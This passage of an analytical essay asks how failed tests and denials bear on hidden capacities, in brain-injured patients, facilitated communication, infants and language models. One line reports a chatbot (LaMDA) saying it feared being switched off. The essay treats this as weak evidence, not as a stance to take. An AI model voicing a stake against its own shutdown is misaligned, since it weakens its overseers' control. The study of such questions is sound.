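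The sanctuary chimpanzees had more experience of being tested, so some of the difference may lie in how readily they showed their abilities. Within the sanctuary, those that had arrived younger solved more problems. They may have arrived at an age when they could still learn certain things, or they may have had more years to learn them. Forss and colleagues tested each chimpanzee only once on most tasks, so their results can't show whether the late arrivals were catching up.

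### What happens when the condition is supplied

The best way to tell the three states apart is to give the being what it lacked and watch how its performance changes.

| Result | What it suggests | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the first attempt | The capacity was masked | Very fast learning, or a tester who gave away the answer |
| Slow improvement | The capacity is forming | Fear that wears off slowly, or growing up |
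| No improvement | The capacity can no longer form | The wrong condition, too little time, or a capacity that was never possible |

The first attempt matters most, because the being has not yet been able to learn from the new test. Experimenters should also avoid giving feedback on its early answers. Leon's sudden fluency easily meets this standard, but a dog that begins to choose the right box after thirty rewarded trials may have learned a rule about the boxes during those trials.

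When improvement is slow, researchers can compare the being with others of the same age that have not yet been given the condition. If the others improve too, age may be responsible. Slow improvement doesn't show that a capacity is purely a product of teaching. Berio and Moore point out that humans evolved to walk, yet children start walking at around twelve months and get better with practice.

Another check is to take the condition away again. A being needs display conditions every time it shows a capacity, but it needs formation conditions only until the capacity has formed. If Robins had gone back to Leon without Gregory and the potato chips, Leon might well have gone quiet. Signers who have learned to understand false beliefs should still understand them when they take a picture test alone. The check can mislead when a display condition has a lasting effect, as when a child who has once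 felt at ease with a tester stays at ease.

If nothing improves, researchers can supply the condition to others at different ages. A kitten that has the use of both eyes from the start develops normal sight, but one that regains it after three months doesn't, which is evidence that normal sight can no longer develop by that age. If the condition helped at no age, the researchers would have to consider that they had picked the wrong condition, or that this kind of being can't acquire the capacity.

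### Present incapacity and potential

When deprivation has stopped a capacity from forming, the argument from non-display can be perfectly sound. A capable tester who finds that a signer doesn't expect people to act on false beliefs may be right. The mistake comes when someone adds a further argument:

1. The being lacks the capacity now.
2. If it had ever had the potential to acquire the capacity, it would have acquired it by now.
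3. Therefore, it never had the potential.

The second premise is false if the being never had the formation conditions. Without them, it would lack the capacity whether or not it had the potential, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the lack of the capacity is no evidence about the potential. This doesn't show that the being had the potential, just as Mill's argument doesn't show that the sexes are equal. If the being had some of the conditions, its failure to develop the capacity may be evidence against the potential, depending on how many beings with the potential would have developed the capacity under the same conditions.

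Better evidence about potential comes from similar beings that had the conditions the deprived one lacked. A deprived kitten's littermates can see, so the kitten almost certainly could have developed sight too, even if it never will now. Similarly, rats of the dull strain raised in enriched cages showed what others of their strain could have learned.

Berio and Moore apply this reasoning to the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language reportedly has no number words and, more controversially, no way of putting one phrase inside another of the same kind. If Pirahã who grow up with Portuguese learn to use both, an inherited inability can't explain the lack. Their evidence so far is thin, since it consists of one fluent Portuguese speaker who is only half Pirahã, but the method is right.

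Tests that ignore potential can still be useful. An examiner in 1869 who failed a woman in Greek because she had never studied it would have judged her Greek correctly, and a school that needed a Greek teacher that week would have been right to hire someone else. But neither could have judged from her result whether she was able to learn the language.

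## How can a hidden capacity be told from an imagined one?

Supplying a missing condition helps only if the being can then show what it can do. Some patients with severe brain injuries can't move at all, and some autistic people neither speak nor write. People have claimed to find hidden abilities in both groups by giving them a new way to respond, using a brain scanner for the patients and a helper to steady the hand at a keyboard for the autistic people. Later work has mostly supported the claim about the patients, though worry about false positives is growing. Controlled tests of the typing showed that the words came from the helpers. Both claims describe a person trapped in a body that won't obey, so we can't tell which to believe from that description alone.

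### Imagining tennis

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues reported on a young woman whose doctors thought she was in a vegetative state, in which people are sometimes awake but show no sign of awareness. The researchers put her in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds and then relax, and at other times to imagine walking through her house. The tennis task activated an area involved in imagining coordinated movements, and the house task activated one that people use to find their way around. Her brain activity looked the same as that of 12 healthy volunteers.

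Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" had set off this activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and occur in areas that process words. The woman's brain activity occurred in other areas and continued until they told her to rest. They also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without instructions, and found no sustained activity. This was the right kind of control, but it included only one person.

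Two of the critics, Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain, said that brain activity isn't enough evidence unless someone has shown that it can't occur without the behaviour it supposedly reflects. Owen and colleagues answered that showing this would take an infinite number of experiments. They were right, but researchers can still measure how often such activity appears when nobody has given a command.

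The Psychologist reported at the time that the neuroscientist Lionel Naccache had a different worry. He asked why the woman didn't move if she was conscious, since her motor pathways were intact. Owen's team could not name a specific obstacle. Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) describes a later answer from the neurologist Jan Claassen and his team at Columbia University, who found evidence that in such patients the brain regions that handle complex thought no longer communicate properly with those that control movement.

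*Consensus on covert awareness*, a 2025 study of expert opinion, describes a follow-up with 54 patients, five of whom could do the imagery task in the scanner. One of the five not only followed instructions but also used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions about his own life. An automatic reaction to the word "tennis" can't explain correct answers, because the questions didn't contain the answers.

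### How many patients can follow commands?

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combines results for 353 adults from six centres. Of these, 241 didn't visibly respond to commands at the bedside. The centres tested them with fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp), or both. The recordings showed that 60 of the 241 (25%) were following commands. Doctors call it *cognitive motor dissociation* when a patient follows commands covertly but doesn't visibly respond.

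The other 112 patients could visibly follow a command or speak intelligibly, but the recordings picked up a response in only 43 of them (38%). Since these patients could follow at least some commands, the 38% is an estimate of the test's sensitivity. When the centres tested their methods on small groups of healthy volunteers, 70% to 100% passed. A researcher who relied on the volunteers' results would therefore have trusted a negative result far too much.

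The recordings probably miss so many people because the task is harder than squeezing a hand. Harvard Gazette's *Study detects ‘hidden consciousness’ in brain injury patients* (2024) describes a typical version, in which patients are told to imagine opening and closing a hand, then told to stop 15 to 30 seconds later. They have to keep this up for minutes. The centres had also set strict thresholds to avoid false positives.

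Using both fMRI and EEG seemed to help. Among the visibly responsive patients, 58% of those who had both tests passed, compared with 31% of those who had only fMRI and 22% of those who had only EEG. For the unresponsive patients, the figures were 46%, 18% and 13%, in the same order. But patients were not randomly assigned to the tests, and the share of unresponsive patients who passed ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. Some of this variation must come from which patients each centre recruited and how it analysed the recordings.

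A failed recording is therefore weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands. If the sensitivity is 38% and the false positive rate is 5%, a failure lowers the probability that the patient can from 50% to only 39%. A careful doctor would keep talking to the patient and test again.

Some patients may also be moving in ways that clinicians miss. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, a 2025 study, used video analysis to look for such responses in the face. This approach keeps the ordinary criterion, a movement on command, but uses a more sensitive way to detect it.

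### Positive results when nobody gave a command

Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) measured how often the EEG methods detect a response to commands that were never given, in the preprint *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*. They took recordings from patients whom nobody had asked to do anything, labelled the recordings as if someone had been giving commands, and ran ten published analyses on them, so every positive result was false.

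Seven of the analyses were positive for 0% to 7% of patients, but the other three were positive for 14%, 22% and 23%. The figures were similar for 730 new patients. Among people in a coma 24 hours after cardiac arrest, the same three analyses were positive for between 12% and 27%.

The faults were common statistical errors. A 2011 analysis treated several measurements made during a single command as independent evidence. When Gorenshtein and colleagues counted each command only once, the analysis's false-positive rate fell from 23% to 0.8% in new patients, and it still detected 93% of the sessions in which stroke patients had been imagining movements. Another analysis used a pass mark so low that about 12% of people would reach it by guessing.

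The third analysis came from *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026), in which 73.8% of patients produced significant results. It searched many settings and moments for the best score, and such a search finds apparent results even in noise. However, the rule that Gorenshtein and colleagues tested only decided who went on to further training. When they also required a check against chance reported in the original study, false positives in their version fell from 22% to 2%.

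These figures can't be taken as the error rates of the original studies, because Gorenshtein and colleagues had to rebuild most of the analyses from published descriptions. When they rebuilt two of the analyses a second way, the results disagreed with the first versions. Patients who hear a command but don't follow it may also produce different brain activity from patients who hear nothing.

Still, the false positive rate makes a great difference to what Bodien and colleagues' 25% means. Let *p* be the share of the 241 unresponsive patients who could follow commands, and *f* the false positive rate. The share who test positive should be

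> 0.249 = 0.384*p* + *f*(1 − *p*).

| False positive rate (*f*) | Share who could follow commands (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 65% |
| 5% | about 60% |
| 14% | about 45% |
| 23% | about 12% |

The calculation assumes that the test is as sensitive in unresponsive patients as in responsive ones, but nobody knows whether it is. The bottom row is also too pessimistic for the study as a whole, because the 2011 analysis was only one of several methods that Bodien and colleagues cite for their centres, and many patients had fMRI as well or instead. If the false positive rate was near 5%, the target for most of the methods, the recordings missed more of the capable patients than they found.

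Columbia University Irving Medical Center (2026), in *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice*, describes an October 2026 study from Columbia in which intensive care patients controlled a beeping tone through EEG electrodes, so they could hear the effect of their own efforts. A recorded voice told them to speed up the beeps by trying to open and close their right hand, and to slow them down by no longer trying. According to Arab 48's *بدون جراحة* (2026), 13 of 41 unresponsive patients managed it, including all eight who had shown cognitive motor dissociation on a separate test. That test may have missed the other five, or they may be false positives.

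Four of the 13 regained consciousness before they left hospital, compared with one of the 28 who couldn't control the tone. A split that uneven would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. The result is encouraging, but a less damaged brain might produce both clearer EEG signals and a better recovery, even in a patient who wasn't conscious during the test. Answers to questions would be better evidence, and Claassen hopes patients will eventually use the system to tell doctors whether they are hungry or in pain.

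### Surgery on newborn babies

Doctors sometimes caused the paralysis themselves. For decades, many of them believed that newborn babies couldn't feel pain. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a 1980s report on newborns who had surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart. 77% of the babies had received muscle relaxants, which paralyse a patient without dulling pain, either alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic.

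Like Putnam's super-spartans, the paralysed babies would have looked the same whether or not they were in pain, so the lack of crying was not evidence either way. Other babies did cry and pull away from needles, but a doctor who believed that babies felt no pain could call this a reflex.

In a trial published in 1987, K. J. S. Anand and his colleagues looked for a sign that didn't depend on muscles. They studied 16 premature babies who were having the same heart operation under nitrous oxide, and also gave some of them fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The babies who didn't get fentanyl had higher levels of adrenaline, noradrenaline and cortisol, hormones the body releases under stress, for up to 24 hours after surgery. They also needed more help with breathing and had more complications. In a second trial, with 36 newborns, the general anaesthetic halothane also reduced stress hormones.

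Surgery can raise stress hormones even in an unconscious adult, so fentanyl might have lowered the babies' hormones without changing what they felt. But the hormone evidence, together with crying in babies who could cry, made the old belief much harder to defend. Doctors also had a reason to give fentanyl without first settling whether the babies felt pain, because those who got it recovered better.

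### The facilitator's picture

Facilitated communication, or typing with physical support from a helper called a facilitator, started in Australia in the 1970s and 1980s, when Rosemary Crossley used it with teenagers who had cerebral palsy. *Perspective*, an article sympathetic to the method, says the facilitator steadies the typist's movements, discourages impulsive typing and gives emotional support. The original aim was to withdraw the physical support as the typist improved.

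The idea behind facilitated communication was reasonable at first, because cerebral palsy often impairs control of the hands but leaves many people's thinking intact. Then people with severe intellectual disabilities or autism, who had never shown that they could read, began to type fluent sentences. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* mentions a court that let a girl leave her institution and go to school after she typed that she wanted to.

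Douglas Wheeler and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, tested whether typed answers came from the typist or the facilitator. They asked 12 autistic people to type the names of everyday objects shown in pictures, with help from nine facilitators who worked with them. The facilitator saw the same picture, a different one or none. The typists never produced the right word for a picture that only they had seen. When the two pictures differed, the only correct names were for the facilitator's picture.

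Other teams got similar results. Reviews by Ralf Schlosser and colleagues in 2014 and Bronwyn Hemsley and colleagues in 2018 found no sound evidence that the disabled people had written the messages. Like the people who questioned Clever Hans, the facilitators usually didn't know they were giving the answers, and many were shocked by their own results.

Defenders replied that the tests had withheld the conditions typists needed to show their ability. An anxious typist might freeze in front of a sceptical researcher, or have trouble finding the right word on demand. Leon's case is a good reason to take this reply seriously. But the typists named objects easily, in the same room and with the same researchers, whenever the facilitator had seen the same picture. Fear or word-finding trouble should have spoiled those trials too. Fear also can't explain how a typist could name a picture that only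 the facilitator had seen.

The results are about who wrote the words, and they don't show that the typists had no language of their own, just as Pfungst's experiments didn't show that Hans had no sense of number. A person whose facilitator has been writing for him may understand a good deal of speech, but that would have to be tested another way.

More recent work gives defenders some support, but none of it replaces the picture test. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* found stylistic traces of both the typist and the facilitator in facilitated writing. The researchers conclude that typists aren't passive, but accept that their method can't show who originated a particular sentence. A facilitator could also write in a different style for each client, as a novelist does for each character, without noticing.

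### Letterboards

In the methods now in dispute, the speller taps letters on a board held up by a helper, who usually doesn't touch the speller. Soma Mukhopadhyay developed one of these, the *rapid prompting method*, for her autistic son and brought it to the United States in 2001. *Spelling to Communicate* is similar. WSJ Free Expression's *Is the Rapid Prompting Method a Miracle or Mirage?* reports a 2018 study in which 17% of 535 special education teachers in Tennessee said they used rapid prompting every day, although nobody had rigorously tested whether it works.

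A helper who no longer holds the speller's hand can still guide the spelling by shifting the board slightly, leaning, or calling out a prompt when the finger wanders. Vikram Jaswal and colleagues (2020) tracked the eyes of nine experienced letterboard users and found that they usually looked at a letter before pointing to it. This suggests that they were aiming at the letters, though critics pointed out that the assistant holding the board could have influenced where they looked. Jaswal's team didn't ask the spellers about anything that the assistant hadn't seen or heard.

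The argument has become political. PhillyVoice's *MAHA's treatments for autism* (2026) describes how Elizabeth Bonker, who is 28 and can't talk, typed on a keyboard held by her mother to call for every nonspeaker over five to get the chance to spell. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had appointed her to a federal autism panel. Professional bodies for psychologists and speech pathologists say the research doesn't support assisted spelling. *New York Times Attacks 'Spelling'*, published by The Defender, an advocacy outlet that sides with the families, reports that senators in New York amended a bill in March 2026 to protect only "validated" methods, meaning those shown to let disabled people communicate for themselves. The bill then stalled.

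The best argument for the spellers is that some of them no longer need anyone to hold the board. Handley, in *Alex Berenson Didn’t Just Get Spellers Wrong*, says his son now types on a mounted keyboard, with nobody touching him or it, and answers questions he couldn't have predicted. If so, his son is the sort of person the critics say they have been unable to find, and a short test could confirm it. Typing without contact isn't quite enough, because a familiar person in view can still give signals.

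### The least dangerous assumption

Many supporters of these methods appeal to a principle from the special education researcher Anne Donnellan. In *The Criterion of the Least Dangerous Assumption* (1984), she argued that when teachers lack conclusive evidence, they should act on whichever assumption would do a student the least harm if it were false. Suppose a school doesn't know whether a silent boy understands stories. Reading to him would waste a little of his time if he doesn't understand, but never reading to him could deprive him of an education if he does.

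This is a rule for making decisions and provides no evidence that the boy understands. A teacher can follow it while thinking that he probably doesn't. The rule also depends on a correct estimate of the harms, and people who used it to defend facilitated communication often assumed that believing in someone's abilities couldn't hurt anyone.

Facilitated messages have hurt people badly. In the early 1990s Janyce Boynton, a facilitator in Maine, helped a nonspeaking teenager type what seemed to be accusations of sexual abuse against her family, and the authorities took the girl from her home. Howard Shane, a speech pathologist, then tested the pair by showing Boynton and the girl different pictures. The typed answers matched what Boynton had seen. She gave up the method and later campaigned against it.

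Anna Stubblefield, a philosophy professor in New Jersey, believed that a severely disabled man had consented to sex with her by typing with her support. A jury convicted her of sexual assault in 2015. An appeals court ordered a new trial, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in 2018.

Less dramatic harms may be more common. The historian Amy Lutz, whose adult son is autistic, says that people who use spelling miss out on teaching that works. She also objects that spelling "turns someone like my son into a puppet". The method is supposed to give people a voice, but the facilitator's words can replace whatever they were trying to communicate by other means, such as pushing a plate away.

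Donnellan's principle still holds in these cases if we apply it to each assumption separately. It is usually safe to assume that a person may understand what we say in front of him, and this is a good reason to speak to him respectfully and read him stories. Assuming that he wrote a particular sentence is riskier, because it can send an innocent father to prison. The principle doesn't justify the second assumption just because the first is safe.

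### Do infants understand false beliefs?

Researchers sometimes remove a plausible obstacle and still disagree about what they found. Children under about four usually fail spoken false-belief tests by naming where the object really is. They may understand that another person is mistaken but be unable to cope with the question.

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) tested 15-month-olds without asking them anything. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. When an actor hadn't seen a toy being moved, these infants looked longer if she reached for its new location than if she reached for its old one, as if they had expected her to be mistaken.

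Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) used a different measure, whether 25-month-olds look in advance at where an actor is about to reach. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* describes the set-up, in which a puppet put a ball in one of two boxes, and a light and a sound then signalled that the actor was about to reach through the window above one of them. In the test, the ball left the scene while she wasn't watching. Most of the 20 children looked first at the window above the box where she would wrongly expect the ball to be. The study became a main support for the view that infants keep track of what others believe, and the experimenters who later showed films to apes used the same idea.

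Several later attempts to reproduce the result failed. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce it with 48 two- to three-year-olds, and again in a preregistered study of 78 children aged 25 months. In *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, only 7 of 22 infants looked first at the place that matched the actor's false belief, no better than chance. A two-lab attempt also failed, although Southgate and Csibra themselves took part.

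These failures weaken the evidence that infants understand false beliefs, but they don't show that infants lack the understanding. A child can pass this test only by anticipating what the actor will do, and many children may not bother to do so even when nobody is mistaken. A group of such children would fail whatever they knew about beliefs. Onishi and Baillargeon's result doesn't depend on anticipation, but the infants might have looked longer only because the actor, the toy and the place appeared in an unfamiliar combination.

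The ManyBabies Consortium, in which hundreds of laboratories run the same infant studies, is first testing whether toddlers and adults expect different actions from a person who knows where an object is and a person who doesn't. This checks the measure before anyone relies on it to test understanding of false beliefs. If toddlers' eye movements don't differ even between these two cases, their failures in the harder false-belief test mean little, but if they do differ, a failure there would be much more informative.

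*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), which looks back on ten years of the consortium's work, reports that some infant findings replicate well and others don't, and that current methods have limits "that larger samples alone cannot resolve". With a bigger sample, researchers can measure more precisely how often infants look at a window, but they still have to know what the look means.

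### Four working rules

Cases where a hidden capacity proved real differ from cases where it was imagined mainly in how people tested for it. Four rules capture most of the difference.

1. Name the obstacle before the test, and give a reason to believe in it apart from the being's failure.
2. Remove the obstacle without supplying the answer.
3. Keep the helper, and whoever interprets the response, from knowing which response is correct.
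4. Say in advance what result would count against the capacity.

Anyone who names the obstacle hiding a capacity commits to a prediction. If a typist's only trouble is an unsteady hand, a facilitator's support should help just as much when the facilitator hasn't seen the picture. Wheeler's typists failed when their facilitators hadn't seen it. Someone who then blames anxiety instead has changed the hypothesis, and needs to say what the new one predicts and test that prediction.

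The second rule explains why the yes-or-no answers from the scanner are so valuable. The scanner picks up whatever the patient imagines, but it has no information about the patient's life. The rule can also be broken in less obvious ways than by guiding a hand. If researchers try hundreds of analysis settings until one produces a result that looks like command-following, they have supplied the answer too, even if nobody went near the patient.

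Blinding has to cover everyone who could shape the result. In Bodien and colleagues' study, the bedside examiners didn't know what the recordings had shown, and the staff who cleaned the EEG data didn't know how the patients had behaved. A facilitator who has overheard the question isn't blind, even if she thinks she is.

The fourth rule must set how many attempts count. Brain-injured patients' alertness varies, so testing them repeatedly makes sense. But if one success is enough, each extra session raises the chance of a false positive. With one of the analyses that Gorenshtein and colleagues examined, 14% of the uninstructed patients "responded" in a single run and 63% in at least one of seven. Researchers can keep the extra sessions and raise the pass mark to allow for them.

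Researchers also need to know that a failure would be evidence against the capacity. If infants looked ahead correctly when the actor knew where the ball was, and wrongly when she was mistaken, that would be evidence that they don't understand false beliefs, but it would not be if they never looked ahead at all.

Newborns can't answer questions, so Anand's trial could follow only a weaker form of the fourth rule. If fentanyl had made no difference to the babies' hormones or recovery, that would have been only weak evidence against pain, because the trial had just 16 babies.

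A speller who types on a mounted keyboard can show that the words are his own. Someone he doesn't know well could show him a short film in another room, then leave before he returns to his keyboard and a trusted person who hasn't seen it. If a goat eats the bride's flowers in the film and he types that, he has shown that he can understand, remember and write, and hardly anyone would have reason to doubt him afterwards. If he gives wrong answers over several days but types correct ones about films the trusted person has also watched, the words are coming from that person.

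## Do failed tests and denials show what language models lack?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a passage, and it writes by choosing likely words one after another. Companies make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude by training these programs further on examples of good answers. A chatbot can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the capacity being tested, although nobody attributes its failures to shyness or a dislike of the reward. It may also say "I have no feelings" because its developers trained it to.

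### Species-fair comparisons

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) asked what we can conclude when a machine makes a mistake that no person would make. He was writing mainly about programs that classify images, which label many photographs about as accurately as people do but get others bizarrely wrong. Such a mistake might come from a deep difference between the program and a human mind, or only from a superficial limit on what the program can show. Firestone argued that researchers had neglected the second possibility and should make "species-fair" comparisons, in which people and machines work under similar constraints.

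*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises his advice as limiting machines like humans, limiting humans like machines, and fitting the task to whoever performs it. Suppose a faint pattern of dots makes a program label a school bus as an ostrich. People aren't fooled, but perhaps only because they can't see the dots, so a fairer test would blur the program's input to match human eyesight. The program must also choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say the picture looks like a bus with some static on it. Researchers could give people the same list.

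An easier test would not remedy every difference between programs and people. If texture is a good guide to what is in the training photographs, a program may learn to rely on texture and ignore shape. It would be unfair to conclude that all such programs see differently from people, but this one may really be poor at recognising shapes. It lacked formation conditions, so it needs different training photographs.

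### Why a capable model might fail

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the same reasoning to language models. Researchers often warn that a model can do well on a test without being competent, but seldom consider that a competent model might do badly. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight", and describe three kinds of interference that make it unsafe.

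The most familiar obstacle is an auxiliary demand, something a task requires besides the ability being tested. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can tell that "Every child has studied" is grammatical and "Every child have studied" isn't. She can ask it which sentence is better English and tell it to answer 1 or 2. Or she can skip the question and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. To pass the first test, the model must understand a question about grammar as well as the grammar itself.

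*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared the two methods on openly available models. Models did worse when they had to answer a question than when the researchers read off the probabilities, and the gap was largest for models that were small or had little training. The same happened when models had to write out an answer instead of choosing one. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. A model that didn't write the correct price of the coat ($1.50) might still rate it as more probable than the tempting wrong answer ($3).

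Part of the gap between writing and choosing may come from guessing. A model that guesses will be right about half the time when it compares two prices, but will almost never write the correct price. The grammar result is easier to interpret, because guessing would give 50% with either method. The gap shrank as models grew, so it probably matters much less for today's large chatbots. Researchers still cite the result as a warning about test design, as in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*.

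Uneven demands can also create a false difference between humans and models. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the dogs holds are rusty". Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

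The models Lampinen tested date from 2023 or earlier. The review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) finds that models now outperform people on this kind of agreement, though they process the sentences very differently and do much worse on tests unlike their training material.

### More time to think

Models can also fail because they can do only a limited amount of computation before they answer. A standard model does a fixed amount for each word it writes, and some problems need more. If it has to answer such a problem at once, it will fail however good its methods are, much as most people fail at long division without paper. When it can write out its reasoning first, each step gives it more computation and something to build on. Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2025 study in which a model solved more hard mathematics and science problems when researchers let it write more before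 answering.

They also describe an experimental model, Huginn, that repeats an internal step instead of writing anything down. One test sentence describes someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who needs larger jars because "the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions Huginn preferred "jars" for the blank, and after more it preferred "glow sticks". With only two possible answers, it could have got this sentence right by luck, but its scores on whole sets of reasoning problems also rose with the number of repetitions. Nobody had retrained it or given it a hint in between, so the extra computation is a clear case of a display condition.

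The last kind of obstacle lies inside the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. The network first memorised the sums it saw. It later developed a general method for adding, but kept failing new sums until the memorised answers that masked this method had faded. The researchers could identify the method by examining the network's internal workings, so their evidence, like the brain recordings of unresponsive patients, didn't depend on the missing behaviour.

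### Passing for the wrong reason

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more concerned that tests overestimate models. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture she gave in 2025, she lists several ways a model can pass a test without having the ability being tested. The test questions may have been in its training data. It may have seen similar questions and pieced together an answer from them. Or the test may contain an accidental pattern that reveals the answers, as von Osten's head movements did.

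One remedy is to change the questions in ways that shouldn't matter. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at several kinds of analogy, such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?" Martha Lewis and Mitchell then made up alphabets in which some letters were out of order or symbols replaced the letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

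Webb's team replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models did badly without a tool such as a program they could run. This suggestion is reasonable and testable. If counting was the only obstacle, a model with such a tool should do about as well on a scrambled alphabet as on the ordinary one. If it still does much worse, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation becomes more likely.

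Mitchell's group also tested three more recent systems, OpenAI's o3 and versions of Claude and Gemini, on visual puzzles called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The models received the grids as arrays of numbers standing for colours, and had to state the rule they were using as well as give an answer. When their answer was correct, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. One of o3's rules was wrong but happened to produce the right grid. One of Gemini's relied on the sizes of the numbers used as colour codes, which people looking at colours couldn't have noticed.

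But when the models received pictures instead of numbers, they sometimes stated the right rule and then drew the wrong grid, for instance because they misjudged its dimensions. The same test could therefore overestimate a model in one format and underestimate it in another. Newer models have scored much higher on related puzzles, but a score alone doesn't show which rule they followed.

A prompt can also supply the answer. The models might have learned from Lampinen's examples what the task was, or they might have learned how to do it. Researchers can tell which by using examples that show only the format, such as sentences without nesting, and then testing the model on nested ones. They should also settle on a prompt before they see the test results, because someone who tries 200 prompts and reports the best has the same problem as a laboratory that tries hundreds of settings on a brain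 recording.

Some sceptics discount a model's success because the model worked differently from a person. This resembles the double standard Buckner finds in research on animals. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" and think that how widely a method works matters more than whether it is human. A model with a table of memorised sums can't add, because the table is useless for new sums. A model with a general method can add, even if no person would do it that way. By this standard, the poor results on unfamiliar tests in the 2026 review count against the models' competence, but the difference in processing doesn't.

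### Trained denials and trained claims

In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, published conversations in which LaMDA, one of the company's chatbots, told him it deeply feared being switched off. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) notes that people soon found it wasn't hard to get language models to report the reverse. LaMDA had also learned from a vast amount of text in which people talk about consciousness, so it could have produced such sentences without having any experiences.

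A model's denial that it has feelings is similarly weak evidence that it lacks them. Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text, then train it on sample conversations in which an assistant answers well, and finally adjust it to give the kinds of answer that human raters, or a program that imitates them, prefer. Nobody involved can check whether the model feels anything. If raters prefer "As an AI, I have no feelings", the model will learn to write that whether or not it is true.

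Suppose training makes a model deny having experiences 92% of the time, and that it would do so equally often with or without them. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then 0.92 divided by 0.92, which is 1, so the denial is no evidence either way. If other developers train a model to claim feelings 92% of the time, its claims are just as uninformative. **A self-report is evidence about an inner state only to the extent that the state affects the report.**

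People, too, learn from others how to talk about feelings. But a child who has learned the word "hurt" from her parents uses it when she falls and injures her knee and stops when she feels better, so her use of the word depends on the state of her body as well as on what she was taught.

### Denial in 115 models

In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) measured how often 115 models from more than 25 providers deny having preferences or experiences. In each of about 40 conversations, a model was asked to say what creative writing prompt it would choose "purely for your own enjoyment", write the piece, then describe the "texture or quality" of its thinking and rate it on 16 scales, such as cool to warm. Another language model judged whether the replies contained a denial, and people checked a sample.

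Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the 4,595 conversations, and in 18.0% they denied having experiences in the final survey. A model that denied preferences at the start of a conversation was roughly four times as likely to deny experiences at the end.

Denial rates varied widely between providers. Models in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family issued denials in 82% to 95% of conversations at both steps, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went from 5% at the first step to 85% in the survey. Qwen and Llama models are unlikely to differ this much in what they experience, so the results mostly reflect how companies train their models. Most models, 84 of the 115, seldom issued a denial at either step, which fits poorly with DeTure's claim that the major laboratories have quietly agreed that models should deny consciousness.

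The low rates aren't evidence of experience, because the survey may have encouraged the models to report it. The introduction included facts about how language models work, citations of recent research on introspection and a request for honest self-reports. But the first question, about the texture of the model's thinking, presupposed that there was a texture to describe, which Orne would have called a demand characteristic.

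DeTure also argues that the denials misrepresent the models, and compares a model to an employee whose company has trained him to deny having opinions about his work. We wouldn't believe the employee, but mainly because we know that people nearly always have such opinions. We have no similar background knowledge about language models. DeTure's evidence that the models have preferences is that they go on to choose a prompt. But they had to write something, and a program that picked topics at random would also have chosen one. Better evidence would be consistent choices that a model stuck to even when that meant giving something up.

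DeTure also saw meaning in the prompts that models chose after denying that they had preferences. Many were about thresholds, lost archives and the silence between heartbeats, and a language model that analysed 100 of the prompts called them a vivid portrait of a self. But these themes are common in novels and poems, so a model without a self could easily learn them from its training. DeTure, who credits Claude as a co-author, accepts that nobody knows whether any of the models is conscious.

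### Where the denials come from

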